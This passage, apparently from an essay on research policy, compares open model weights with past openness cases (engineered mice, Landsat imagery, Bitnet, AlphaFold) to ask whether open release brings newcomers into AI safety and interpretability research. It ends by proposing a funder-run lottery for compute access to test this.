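The gains were very uneven. Agrawal and Goldfarb sorted the universities into three equal tiers by earlier research funding. Collaboration between top-tier and middle-tier universities rose by 133%, and the increase was greatest where the two were close together. Middle-tier universities also published more papers overall, but bottom-tier universities did not. Agrawal and Goldfarb give MIT and Northeastern as one example of a top-tier and a middle-tier university working together in the same area. The two universities later collaborated on ROME.

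Personal ties seem to have mattered too. In a sample of 163 collaborations, a significant fraction involved people who had previously worked or studied at the same institution, mostly as professor and student or postdoc. Similarly, *ICT, Collaboration, and Innovation*, a later study of patents, found that inventors with university connections patented substantially more after Bitnet arrived, mostly in new teams, but corporate inventors without such connections did not.

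The mouse and Landsat studies support the idea that cheaper access brings in newcomers, and the Landsat study extends this to new places. The Bitnet study supports the view that people with good connections benefit most. Its main measure was joint papers, which would miss people who used the network to work alone, but the bottom tier's total output didn't rise, which suggests there weren't many such people.

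### How far a model resembles them

A downloaded model is most like an engineered mouse because its owner once decided who could use it and on what terms, and now a repository will supply a copy to almost anyone. Openness had less effect on oncomice, which many researchers could already get, than on the other kind of engineered mouse. Interpretability researchers already had GPT-2 and BERT, so the newer open models may have had a similarly modest effect on who entered the field, except where a question needed a more capable model.

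DuPont's agreements also covered the same mice that researchers had previously struggled to obtain. Developers seldom release a leading closed model in this way. They release a different model, often a weaker one, so we usually cannot compare how the same model was used before and after it became open.

The comparison with Landsat depends on what newcomers can do better than established researchers. A scientist in Sichuan had a reason to study local disease and knew the area. A researcher in Addis Ababa has a similar advantage in testing whether a model refuses dangerous requests in Amharic, but much of that work requires only prompts, not weights. Local knowledge is of little help in tracing how a model does arithmetic. It may therefore bring fewer newcomers into safety research that needs weights than it brought into satellite research.

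Computing costs are a more serious problem for the comparison with Landsat. Once one scientist had bought an image, others could use copies at almost no cost. Model weights can be copied as cheaply, but every experiment uses processor time that somebody has to pay for. That matters little for small models, but the largest ones are of little use to researchers without GPUs, even if the download is free.

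Bitnet connected people, so its results are a better guide to the effects of the remote mentoring, forums and shared code that surround open models than to the effects of the weights themselves. The results suggest that a group at a middling university near MIT would gain more than an isolated one, and that former students of leading researchers would gain more than people without such ties. Belinkov moved from MIT to Haifa and kept working with former colleagues, which fits that pattern, although one career is hardly a test of it.

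### Studies of AI models themselves

No published study appears to have estimated how releasing a language model's weights changed who writes papers on safety or any other subject. The closest causal evidence concerns AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. *The Role of AI in Facilitating Interdisciplinary Collaboration* (2025) tracked how likely structural biologists were to work with computer scientists, using 2019 as the baseline. It found no significant effect in 2020, which it attributes to publication delays. Collaboration then increased, but the effect declined from 2022 to 2024.

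The study attributes the decline to better tutorials and simpler tools, including a web version, that let biologists manage without specialist partners, but it didn't test this directly. If this explanation is right, the Bitnet pattern may apply mainly to the early years of a technology. Researchers outside the hubs might at first need a partner who knows how to work with open models, then rely on partners less as programs such as NNsight improve. But biologists already know how to use AlphaFold's output, while interpretability researchers have to decide what to look for inside a model and whether they have found it. Easier software helps much less with those decisions.

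*Early Reflections on How Large Language Models are Reshaping Software Engineering Research* (2026) has a design closer to the one needed. It compares collaboration between countries and institutions in three sets of software engineering papers: those from before language models became dominant (2019–2022), later ones that use language models, and later ones that don't. It also records whether researchers used open-weight or commercial models, and which ones newcomers chose.

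This comparison would separate some of the general growth in software engineering from changes specific to language models. It can't isolate the effect of open weights, because many people who use an open model only prompt it, which they could also do with a closed model. Researchers also choose whether to work on language models. If ambitious new groups prefer fashionable subjects, they will write a larger share of the language-model papers even if having the models didn't help them get started.

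A funder could get around that problem by holding a lottery among qualified applicants for time on a service like NDIF. Comparing what the winners and losers published over the next few years would show whether access made a difference. This would measure the combined effect of open weights and computing, which may be more useful to know for the largest models. To separate the two, the funder could give some winners the same computing budget but restrict them to closed models.
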